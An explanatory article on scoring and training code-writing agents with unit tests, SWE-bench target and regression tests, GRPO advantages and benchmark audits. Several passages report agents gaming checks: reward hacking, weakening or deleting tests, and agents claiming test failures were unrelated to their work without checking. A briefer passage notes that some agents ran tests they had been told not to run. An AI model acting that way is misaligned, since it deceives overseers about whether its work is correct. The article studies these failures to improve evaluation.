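# Scoring code-writing agents: unit tests, pass@k, regression checks and token cost

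## How code-writing agents are scored and trained on the score

A code-writing agent is a language model that uses tools to open and edit files, run commands and read their output. It works over many steps until it submits a change to a program. People score these changes to compare how often different agents get programming tasks right, or to train an agent to score higher. In both cases, the score is usually based on automatically running the submitted code against tests and recording which ones pass.

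A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code with a known input and checks the result. A test for a function that adds two numbers might call it with 2 and 3 and fail unless it returns 5. A test suite is a collection of such tests, which a developer can run with one command after every change.

An attempt is one complete try by an agent at one task, ending in submitted code. Papers also call it a rollout, a sample or a trajectory. In *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents on real codebases, an attempt begins with the codebase in its original state and ends once the tests have returned a result for the submitted change. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, limits how much text the model can have in view and cuts the attempt off when it runs too long. The evaluation in *FC-SWE* used a harness called SWE-agent,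 set to allow about 64,000 tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of one) in view and at most 100 exchanges between model and tools. The same model could score differently with another harness or other limits, so a score always describes a model and a harness together.

### From comparing text to running code

In 2021, researchers usually scored a code-writing model by comparing its output, as text, with a reference solution. One common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts how many short word sequences two texts share. BLEU takes little compute and doesn't require running the code, but a wrong answer can resemble the reference more closely than a correct one does. If the reference is `return a + b`, the incorrect `return a - b` differs from it by one character, while the correct `return sum([b, a])` looks quite different.

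Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that text matching can't recognise all the programs that behave like a given reference, because they are too many and too varied. To check this, they computed BLEU, a text-matching score, for programs that Codex, an early OpenAI model, had written for a set of problems. The scores of programs that passed the tests overlapped heavily with those of programs that failed, and failing programs often scored higher than working ones. A program that passes a handful of tests may still have a bug, but one that fails a test certainly behaves differently from the reference, so a high BLEU score for a failing program is wrong.

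Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises that each ask for one function and have 7.7 tests on average. They wrote the exercises by hand because the public code on which models train already contains solutions to most published ones. Codex solved 28.8% with a single sample per problem, and its predecessor GPT-3 solved none. Those scores are now out of date, but scoring code by running tests is still in use. Unlike text comparison, this method requires running untrusted code, which is dangerous, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, a sealed environment that kept the generated programs away from the host machine and the network.

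Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers and judged execution the most faithful signal wherever tests exist. Text similarity is still used, mainly where there are no tests or where running them takes too many resources. For instance, code-completion tools often produce fragments that cannot run by themselves. SWE-RL, one system in the survey, trains on repairing whole codebases and uses a similarity score instead of test runs.

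### One task, from issue to verdict

HumanEval's functions stand alone, so a wrong answer can't break any other code. But working programmers mostly change code that other code depends on. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds a benchmark from that kind of work, using the public history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. GitHub is a site where developers keep a project's files in a repository, report bugs as "issues" and propose changes as "pull requests".

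One of Jimenez and colleagues' tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that HuberRegressor, which fits a regression model, crashed when given true/false values instead of numbers. A developer submitted a pull request that fixed the library's code and added a test that feeds HuberRegressor true/false values. Jimenez and colleagues split each pull request like this into the fix and the test. They restored the repository to its state before the fix, added only the new test code, and ran the tests. Then they added the developer's fix and ran the tests again.

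SWE-bench uses the two runs to sort the tests. Those that failed before the fix and passed after it are the target tests (FAIL_TO_PASS), which check that the problem is gone. Those that passed both times are the regression tests (PASS_TO_PASS), which check that the fix didn't break existing behavior. The remaining tests aren't used. The scikit-learn task has one target test and nine regression tests. SWE-bench selected all its tasks with the same procedure. Of 93,139 pull requests, 11,407 had been accepted by the project, addressed an issue and changed test files, and 2,294 of those ran cleanly and had at least one target test.

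The agent receives the issue text and the rewound repository, but never sees the developer's fix or the new test code. When it submits, the grader resets the repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's change and runs the test files. A change that will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, scores zero. A test missing from the output counts as a failure. The task is resolved if every target and regression test passes, and the agent's benchmark score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

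On the scikit-learn task, Claude 2, an Anthropic model of that time, wrote a new helper function to convert true/false values into numbers. It had no tools. The researchers gave it the files that needed editing, and it wrote one change. The developer had instead passed an extra argument to an existing checking function in the library. Both fixes pass, though their code looks quite different. Jimenez and colleagues remark that the developer's version is cleaner, but the pass/fail result does not reflect this.

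Later benchmarks have kept the rule. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes a software repair agent, defines "resolved" in the same way and reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that human reviewers selected for clearer issue texts and more reliable tests. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists more benchmarks derived from SWE-bench that cover other programming languages, issues with screenshots, and longer tasks.

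### Eight attempts at one task

The scoring calculations below use an invented example in which one agent makes eight attempts at a task with 10 target tests and 200 regression tests. This task is larger than most. The median SWE-bench task has one target test and 51 regression tests, although a few tasks with very large suites raise the average number of target tests to 9.1. The last column uses Jimenez and colleagues' names for the possible outcomes.

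| Attempt | Target tests passed (of 10) | Regression tests passed (of 200) | Tokens (thousands) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 200 | 400 | Resolved |
| B | 10 | 197 | 150 | Breaking Resolved |
| C | 9 | 200 | 300 | Partially Resolved |
| D | 8 | 200 | 200 | Partially Resolved |
| E | 4 | 200 | 100 | Partially Resolved |
| F | 0 | 200 | 10 | No-Op |
| G | 10 | 200 | 900 | Resolved |
| H | 6 | 185 | 240 | Work in Progress |

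Only A and G resolve the task. B fixes the reported problem but breaks three things that used to work. F passes all 200 regression tests because it changes nothing. Outcomes like F's used to be common. In one of the SWE-bench experiments, 471 of the 1,078 changes by Claude 2 that applied successfully left every regression test passing and every target test failing.

The single-attempt success rate, written pass@1, is 2 out of 8 here, or 25%. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, needs a separate estimator.

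### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a numerical reward for the result, and changes so that high-reward results become more likely. The simplest reward for code is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. In the table, A and G earn 1 and the other six earn 0.

A reward of 1 means little until one knows what to expect. On an easy task nearly every attempt earns it, while on a hard one it marks something worth repeating. Older methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper way under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO): let the model attempt the same task several times and use the group's own average as the expectation. Each attempt then has an advantage, which says how far its reward lies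 above or below that average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. For the eight invented attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Attempts A and G each get (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and the others each get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

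These values use the standard deviation of all eight rewards, as in the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning. Liufu and colleagues compare each attempt with only the other seven, which turns the same rewards into about +2.27 and −0.59. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compares each attempt with the other seven but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.86 and −0.29. All three methods give the same signs but different sizes, so advantages from different papers cannot be compared directly.

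The update then gives every token the model wrote during an attempt that attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of the tokens in A and G and lowers the probability of those in the other six attempts, with a limit on the size of each update. Text from tools, such as file contents, is given no weight. Any detours in G's 900,000 tokens get the same +1.73 as the useful steps, and C, which fell one test short of passing, gets the same negative advantage as F, which did nothing. Liufu and colleagues make one exception, giving a flat −5 to any message with a malformed tool call, even if the attempt passed.

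### Groups with identical rewards

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator in the formula is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The update multiplies each attempt's contribution by its advantage, so the group contributes nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. *RLVP* (2026) illustrates the first case with four attempts at one bug fix, all of which fail the hidden test, so the model does not change. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the spread of rewards within the group drives the update, however many attempts fail.

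The chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures depends on how hard the task is for the model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% at p = 0.5, 90% at p = 0.25, and 34% at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95.

Zhu and colleagues trained two models on repository tasks with a batch size of 64 and eight attempts per task, and discarded the groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Their ordinary training recipe left an average of 25.9 usable groups per batch for the smaller model and 30.9 for the larger one, so more than half of the attempts were wasted. *DAPO* (2025) draws more tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups, which keeps the update at full size but does not recover the compute used on discarded attempts. Zhu and colleagues instead steer groups towards a 50% pass rate, where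 the contrast between success and failure is greatest. They present this as a target for signal strength and do not claim that such tasks make the best overall curriculum.

### Measuring with a score and optimising it

Measuring an agent means scoring it without changing it, while optimising it means changing it to raise its score. The same score can be useful for one purpose and poor for the other. For example, eight failures out of eight attempts and eight successes out of eight are both useful results for comparing agents, but under the formula above, neither changes the model in training.

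Errors in the score also have different effects in measurement and in training. Suppose the developer in the invented example had not written the one target test that C fails. C would then count as resolved. Someone measuring the agent would report 3 successes out of 8 instead of 2, an overstatement of 12.5 percentage points, and could correct it on learning of the gap. In training, A, C and G would each get an advantage of about +1.29, so the code with the bug would be reinforced as strongly as the code without it, and later attempts would contain the bug more often. If the faulty version is also easier to find than the full fix, it can replace the full fix in later attempts. The extreme case, in which an agent obtains the reward without doing the task, is called reward hacking. Chen and colleagues had made the same distinction for text similarity, noting that optimising BLEU is not equivalent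 to optimising correctness.

Training on test verdicts does improve scores on other tasks. Liufu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 4,518 tasks from R2E-Gym, using GRPO with a group size of eight and an all-or-nothing reward. Its first-attempt success rate on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified rose from 27.9% to 38.9%. An 11-point gain on a separate benchmark is hard to explain by memorisation. But both collections use tests to judge solutions, and if their tests miss the same errors, a model that had learned to exploit this would also score higher.

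## Checking that the tests accept right code and reject wrong code

The 210 tests in the invented example determine which attempts count as successes, so a mistake in one test changes every score that depends on it. A suite can accept wrong code (a false positive) or reject correct code (a false negative). Finding false positives requires examining the attempts that passed, and finding false negatives requires examining those that failed. A simpler check, which needs no agent, comes before either search.

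### Running the suite on code with a known verdict

The two test runs that SWE-bench uses to sort its tests also validate a suite. The suite must fail on the old code, and every required test must pass on the reference fix, the change the project's developers accepted. If the suite passes on the old code, an agent can earn full marks by changing nothing. If a required test fails on the reference fix, something is wrong with the tests or the machine that runs them, and other correct fixes will probably fail too.

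*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a more automated version of this check. The team's pipeline turns GitHub pull requests into training tasks and gives each one a script that returns a single pass or fail. The script should fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. If it doesn't, an agent repairs the script and the pipeline checks it again.

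One run of each kind may not be enough, because some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran suspicious tests 20 times on the reference fix to filter out the flaky ones (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*).

But the check covers only two programs, and agents will submit many others. Suppose the old code for an addition function returns `a - b`, the reference fix returns `a + b`, and the only test calls the function with 2 and 3 and expects 5. The old code fails and the reference fix passes, so the suite passes the check. But a function that always returns 5 also passes the test. Now suppose the developer adds a test that calls the function with a word and expects "numbers only", the error message the reference fix prints. The suite still passes the check, but it now rejects a correct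 function whose message is "please enter numbers".

### What each mistake does to a measurement and to training

Let c be the share of an agent's attempts that are really correct, f the share of wrong attempts that the tests accept, and m the share of correct attempts that they reject. The pass rate that the benchmark reports is then

$$\text{reported pass rate} = c(1 - m) + (1 - c)f$$

If f and m are both 10%, an agent that is right half the time scores 50%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. An agent that is right 20% of the time scores 26%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, so a true gap of 70 points shrinks to 56. Correct code makes up under 3% of the 20% agent's recorded failures but half of the 90% agent's, so a benchmark's maintainers should worry more about false negatives as agents improve.

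The formula assumes that f and m are the same for every agent. But some agents write more wrong code that passes weak tests, and then the ranking can be wrong too.

In training, a false positive reinforces a bug, as happened with attempt C when the developer left out a test. A false negative makes a correct fix less likely. Suppose C is correct but fails one target test, which requires a particular error message that the issue never mentions. C then gets an advantage of −0.58 instead of about +1.29, while attempts A and G, which happened to use the expected wording, get +1.73 instead of +1.29.

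If the unstated requirement is so odd that all eight attempts fail, the group wastes compute, but the model learns nothing false from it. The same is true if a suite accepts all eight attempts. Suites that grade some attempts correctly and others incorrectly cause the damage, and they are harder to notice.

### Wrong code that passes

HumanEval's test suites were so small that wrong programs could easily pass. In 2023, the EvalPlus project showed this by adding about 80 times as many tests, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

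Benchmarks that use real repositories have a different weakness. Developers write tests to confirm a particular fix, so the tests may miss mistakes that someone else could make on the same task.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss regressions that the repository's other tests would catch. Wang and colleagues took 877 passing attempts by three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran all the other test files in each repository too, ignoring tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces at the ends of lines. They found that 68 attempts (7.8%) broke something that worked under the reference fix. Correcting for this lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points. For anyone building a score, running the full set of tests is the fix that takes the least work, because the developers have already written them.

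Code can pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that gives a language model the reference fix and the agent's fix and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing attempts. One of these attempts addressed a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, which raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The agent's fix skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error but also made the library accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

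An attempt that behaves differently from the reference fix can still be right. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing attempts by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue text didn't give enough detail. One of those 51 fixed a crash when a user saved a Matplotlib figure to disk. After the figure is loaded again, an attribute called `canvas` is empty under the agent's fix but still available under the reference fix, and it's unclear from the issue which the user wanted.

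Wang and colleagues extrapolate from the 22 to estimate that 11.0% of passing attempts are wrong and that this inflates scores by 6.4 points on average (their abstract gives 6.2). They count all 51 undecided cases as acceptable. If every attempt with different behavior counted as wrong, scores would fall by 17.3 points. The true figure depends mostly on how one interprets vague issues.

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests by having GPT-5 write more of them for each task, including some aimed at lines that the fix affects and that no test had run. GPT-5 then wrote "mutants", versions of the reference fix with a subtle error that still passed the original tests, and wrote further tests to catch them. The initial generated tests exposed at least one wrong attempt on 190 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Targeting unexecuted lines raised this only to 198, and adding the tests based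 on mutants raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result, so the lines that tests run are a poor guide to the errors they catch.

One task from Django, a web framework, is to pass a database password through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The reference fix converts the password to text first, but the original test doesn't check for this because its only password, "secret", is already text. Twenty-five attempts passed without the conversion, but they fail when the password is a number.

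The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing attempts by the 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Of 100 rejected attempts examined, 47 were attributed to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Harder benchmarks can also have weak tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than Verified, scores dropped by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

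Stronger tests can also reject correct code. On 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues found that their generated tests demanded details specific to the reference fix, and they corrected these tests by hand. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Without such an inspection, generated tests would remove some false positives but add false negatives.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by starting from the task description. An AI agent splits the description into separate requirements, looks through one passing attempt for likely violations, and writes a test for each. Each test must pass on the reference fix and fail on the attempt. A second agent then compares the tests with the description alone and discards any that require something the description doesn't.

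One attempt that failed this audit was supposed to let users assign values to a list in reverse order. When a user assigns a list to its own reversal, the code overwrites the list while still reading from it. With `a = [1, 2, 3, 4]`, the statement `a[::-1] = a` should give `[4, 3, 2, 1]`, but the code gives `[1, 2, 2, 1]`. The official tests missed this bug because they always assigned a separate list.

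Across five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 34.4% of the attempts by recent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that had passed the benchmarks' tests (1,545 of 4,487). The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, which uses tests written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones.

There is reason to treat the 34.4% with caution. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper method on three of the benchmarks, auditing a few attempts per task and running the resulting tests on all the others. This rejected 1,863 attempts, of which the full audit had rejected only 49.2%, so more than 900 attempts failed a shared test but passed the full audit. Either the full audit missed hundreds of real errors, or many of the tests require things the task descriptions don't specify. Yao and colleagues mostly blame vague descriptions. If they are right,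 some of the full audit's rejections may have the same cause, since its final judge is also a language model.

The results for SWE-bench Verified can be set side by side:

| Audit | Passing attempts | Share judged wrong | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all developer tests | 877 | 7.8% | An existing test fails |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate | 877 | 11.0% | Human inspection of 77 differing attempts |
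| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 19.8% | A generated test fails, after manual correction of the tests |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 | 7.6% | A generated test fails, and a second AI agent finds it fair |

The studies differ in their agents as well as their methods. Yao and colleagues audited only GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark, while Yu and colleagues used leaderboard entries collected up to the end of 2025. The lower rate could therefore come from a better model or a stricter standard of proof. Even at the lowest rate, about one passing attempt in thirteen is wrong.

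### Correct code that fails

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) explains that three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark to choose the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, but that this screening missed flawed tests. OpenAI later had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these 138 tasks had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

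That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that always wrote correct code, but never guessed what those tests demanded, would score about 84%. OpenAI notes that the best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. Much of the remaining gap could therefore have come from flawed tests. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model kept failing, and false negatives are more common among such tasks than in the whole benchmark.

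OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then published an audit of that benchmark too in July 2026. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement, and describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

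"Broken" tasks here include those whose tests reject right code and those whose tests accept wrong code. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that AI agents first investigated the tasks and that five engineers then reviewed each one they flagged. The engineers found thin test coverage, which lets wrong code through, in 9.4% of tasks, while the AI agents found it in 4.1%. The same article puts the best pass rate on the benchmark at 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, an agent with that score must have passed at least a third of them, so the highest possible score isn't 70%.

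These audits count flawed tasks but don't measure how much fixing them changes scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line. People and language models had reviewed the benchmark before release, but users soon reported dozens of problems. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks, released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1, and ran 19 agents on both versions.

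Sixteen of the 28 tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests. In one, the tests required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instructions didn't mention. Twelve had stopped working properly because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since release. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory for even the reference solution. Some tasks had more than one defect.

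The effects varied widely across tasks. On a task that asks for one file that works as both C and Python, the success rate across agents rose from 5.0% to 80.0% after a repair to the tests alone. A similar task with Rust and C rose from 5.0% to 66.7%, and one on outlining cells in images rose from 0% to 53.3%. Agents had already been solving these tasks, but the tests rejected their solutions. On a task about typesetting a document, success fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. A fault in the old environment had left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it had accepted wrong ones.

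The order of the 19 agents stayed much the same, but scores changed by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs didn't help agents too weak to solve them.

Test writers can fix a test that requires something unstated by adding the requirement to the instructions or by loosening the test so that it accepts any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues mostly prefer loosening the test, because telling the agent what the grader checks can give away part of the answer. For the database task, they added the requirement to the instructions because leaving the file alone was a real requirement. They set resource limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests had needed.

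AI agents searched for the defects, and people made the final decisions. The agents were poor at recognizing tasks that had broken since release, and often disagreed about them. Rerunning the reference solution found these tasks without any judgment, so the initial check is worth repeating on a schedule.

### Screening tasks before training

A training set may hold many thousands of tasks, too many to have six engineers review each one, so the Qwen team built an AI judge to screen them. The judge can open the repository, run commands and read the tests. It checks whether the instruction says enough for someone to do the work, and whether the tests check what the instruction asks for. Some tasks failed the first check because the instruction was only a few words long or referred to a private Slack conversation. Others failed the second because the tests checked something unrelated or expected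 a spelling mistake from the developer's code.

The Qwen team compared the judge's answers with labels from human annotators. Precision is the share of the judge's positive answers that were right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it found. In the version that did best on the second question, whether the tests match, the judge was given worked examples and the reference fix, and the majority of three votes decided. This version reached 100% precision and 83% recall on clear instructions, and 76% precision and 87% recall on matching tests. If a positive answer means a good task, about a quarter of the tasks that pass the second question still have tests that don't match. Including the reference fix raised recall on that question from 79% to 87% and lowered precision slightly.

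The Qwen team also sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them. Bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it solved often. Anyone who picks the "hardest" tasks for training will therefore pick many broken ones. Some unsolved tasks really are hard, so the solve rate is better used to decide which tasks to inspect first than which to delete.

The team then trained a model with and without the filter. With it, the model did better on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team shows these results as curves and gives no figures for the gains. It is also unclear why the filter helped. Removing misleading rewards would help, but so would removing tasks that no attempt could pass, since that leaves more compute for tasks that produce a training signal. A comparison that removed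 the same number of never-solved tasks without judging their quality would help separate the two effects.

### Generated tests can be wrong too

If developers' tests check too little, a model can write more. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write tests for programming-contest problems, where a test is an input and its expected output. A good test has to be sound, meaning that the reference solution gives the expected output, and it has to make a wrong program fail.

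A model rewarded only for writing tests that wrong programs fail can earn full reward with nonsense. For example, a test with 6 as the expected answer to 2 + 3 fails the wrong program, but it also fails every correct one. If the model is rewarded only for sound tests, meaning ones that correct programs pass, it can write trivial tests that every program passes. Requiring both from the start gave the smallest model almost no reward to learn from, so Xu and colleagues trained in two stages. They first rewarded the model for any sound test that didn't copy an example from the problem. Once about 75% of its tests were sound, they rewarded it only for tests that passed the reference solution and failed a particular wrong program. The wrong programs came from the same model's recent attempts, so the tests continued to target its current mistakes.

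The same model also learned to write solutions, and only the dataset's tests decided the reward for those. On one set of contest problems, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a single attempt from 14.4% to 24.1%. When the trained model wrote 16 solutions and chose the one that passed the most of the tests it had generated, it reached 35.4%. The untrained model reached only 18.7% with the same method.

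Xu and colleagues also derived how many tests such a choice needs. Let α be the share of generated tests that are unsound, and δ the share that a wrong program fails and the reference solution passes, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. With N candidate solutions, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong one is at most

$$(N - 1)\, e^{-K(\delta - \alpha)^2 / 2}$$

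The bound holds only if δ is greater than α. For 16 candidates, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% takes 127 tests if δ − α is 0.3 and 1,141 if it is 0.1. Lowering the share of unsound tests can therefore greatly reduce the number of tests needed. The experiment used only 16 generated tests for 16 candidates, too few for the bound to guarantee much, so its gains are an empirical result.

Contest problems suit this method because the correct output usually follows from the problem statement. In a repository, running a new test on the reference fix catches a wrong expected value, but not a requirement that only the reference fix happens to meet. The 53 tasks that Yu and colleagues had to correct by hand had tests of that kind. To find such tests, someone has to run the tests on correct solutions written differently from the reference fix, or compare each test with the task's requirements.

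## Checking whether the agent broke what used to work

Attempt B in the invented example fixes the reported problem but fails some regression tests. Regression tests are easier to obtain than target tests, because they exist before anyone starts on the task and running them on the old code shows which should pass.

### Choosing the tests that must keep passing

The grader first runs the whole existing test suite on the code before the agent changes it, and lists the tests that pass. It leaves out tests that already fail, since the agent can't break them.

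Choosing the regression tests from a single run would let in flaky ones, and the more flaky tests there are, the more likely a correct change is to fail at least one. If each of 200 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, this will happen 18% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, guard against this with repeated runs. Their benchmark, BOBA-BENCH, has 280 chains, each made of 20 consecutive requests from the history of a Python project. The agent carries out each request on the code it left after the previous one. To list the regression tests for a request, Cuadron and Gupta ran the tests three times on the code before the developers' change and three times on the code after it, and kept those that passed in both states. A test that fails one run in ten still has a 53% chance of passing six times in a row, so six runs reliably remove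 only the tests that fail most often. Twenty runs, the number in the PatchDiff study, would cut that chance to 12%. The extra runs would add little computation, because every later attempt at the task uses the same list.

Some flaky tests will still end up on the list. When a listed test fails after the agent's change, the grader can rerun it on both the old and new code. If it sometimes fails on both, the grader should remove it from the list for every attempt. If it sometimes fails only on the new code, the change may have made the program unstable, for example by letting two threads write to the same data, and rerunning the test until it passes would hide a real fault.

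The grader has to save the test files as well as the list, because an agent can edit, rename or delete tests. Cuadron and Gupta restore the saved files before every run and count only tests that report "passed", so deleting or skipping a test doesn't help. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) instead ran the suite as each agent left it and had two language models look for old tests that the agent had weakened. The judges found weakened tests for most of the agents, but in at most 1.8% of any agent's runs on which they reached a verdict. Restoring the files is cheaper and doesn't depend on a judge.

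The restored suite may contain tests that the request made obsolete. If a request changes an error message from "not found" to "missing file", a test that expects "not found" has to fail. A reference fix, when one exists, identifies most of these tests. Of the old tests, SWE-bench requires only those that still pass after the developers' own change. Obsolete tests accumulate over a long project. By the twentieth request in BOBA-BENCH, the developers' code no longer passed 24.5% of the target tests from earlier requests. Cuadron and Gupta record the results of these tests but don't require them to pass. If they were required, the developers' own code would fail 255 of the 280 chains.

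Without a reference fix, someone has to compare each failing test with the request. The agent that wrote the change is a poor choice for this job. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, with each stage extending the agent's earlier code. In 367 stages, the agent's own last test run ended in failure. In 321 of those, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or older than it, but it had run the same test on its starting code in only 23 of the 321. A list of test results made before the agent begins shows automatically which failures are older, so the only remaining question is whether the request made the test obsolete.

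### A gate, a rate and a pooled fraction

A gate rejects an attempt if any listed test fails. In the invented example, B and H fail the gate and the other six pass, including F, which changed nothing. SWE-bench applies this gate together with the target tests. The gate suits a yes-or-no decision about merging a change, but it doesn't distinguish B's 3 broken tests from H's 15.

A regression rate, reported beside the success rate, shows how often an agent breaks code that used to work. Its value depends heavily on what it counts. Two of the eight attempts, B and H, broke something, a rate of 25%. Leaving out F, which had no chance to break anything, gives 2 of 7, or 29%. Of the three attempts that pass every target test (A, B and G), only B broke something, a rate of 33%. The 33% figure matters most to a developer who has seen the new feature working and wants to know whether to trust the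 rest of the code. Counting tests instead of attempts gives 18 broken out of 1,600, or 1.1%. Because the rate varies this much for the same eight attempts, anyone who publishes one has to state its numerator and denominator.

Pooling puts the target and regression tests together and reports the fraction that pass:

| Attempt | Target tests passed (of 10) | Regression tests broken | All tests passed (of 210) | Pooled fraction |
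|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 210 | 100% |
| G | 10 | 0 | 210 | 100% |
| C | 9 | 0 | 209 | 99.5% |
| D | 8 | 0 | 208 | 99.0% |
| B | 10 | 3 | 207 | 98.6% |
| E | 4 | 0 | 204 | 97.1% |
| F | 0 | 0 | 200 | 95.2% |
| H | 6 | 15 | 191 | 91.0% |

F gets 95.2% for doing nothing and ranks above H, which is defensible because H broke 15 tests to fix 6. But the pooled fraction depends on how many tests the developers happened to write for each behavior. For example, C ranks above B because B broke three tests and C missed one. If a single fault caused B's three failures, and the developers had covered that behavior with one test instead of three, B and C would tie at 207 out of 208.

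Real benchmarks show how arbitrary the pooled fraction can be. Cuadron and Gupta counted the tests in three of them. The last column below works out the pooled fraction for unchanged code on a task with the median number of each kind of test:

| Benchmark | Median target tests | Median regression tests | Tasks with any regression test | Pooled fraction for unchanged code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 50 | 97.8% | 98.0% |
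| BOBA-BENCH (single requests) | 2 | 45 | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 3 | 0 | 49.1% | 0% |

An agent that does nothing would score about 98% on a typical task from one benchmark and 0% on a typical task from another. The table also shows that about half the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro have no regression tests, so every attempt at them passes a regression gate.

The gate determines whether an attempt succeeded, and the separate rate shows how much of the failure comes from damage to old code. The two work well together and provide information that pooling would hide.

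### How often agents break working code

Yan and Kjolstad checked whether agents broke working code on 199 tasks in one codebase, Scorch, a compiler that turns calculations on large arrays of numbers into fast code. Most of Scorch's tests generate random arrays, run an operation on them and compare the result with that of an established library. Many parts of Scorch share compiler code, so one mistake can break many operations. Seven agents each attempted every task once. An attempt passed if all the old tests passed, along with all the tests the agent had written for the new feature.

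| Model | Attempts that passed | Attempts that broke at least one old test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.1% | 45.2% |

These models have newer successors, and the task descriptions told the agents not to run the test suite. Some ran it anyway, but the rates mostly come from agents that did not. An agent that runs the old tests before submitting should break fewer of them.

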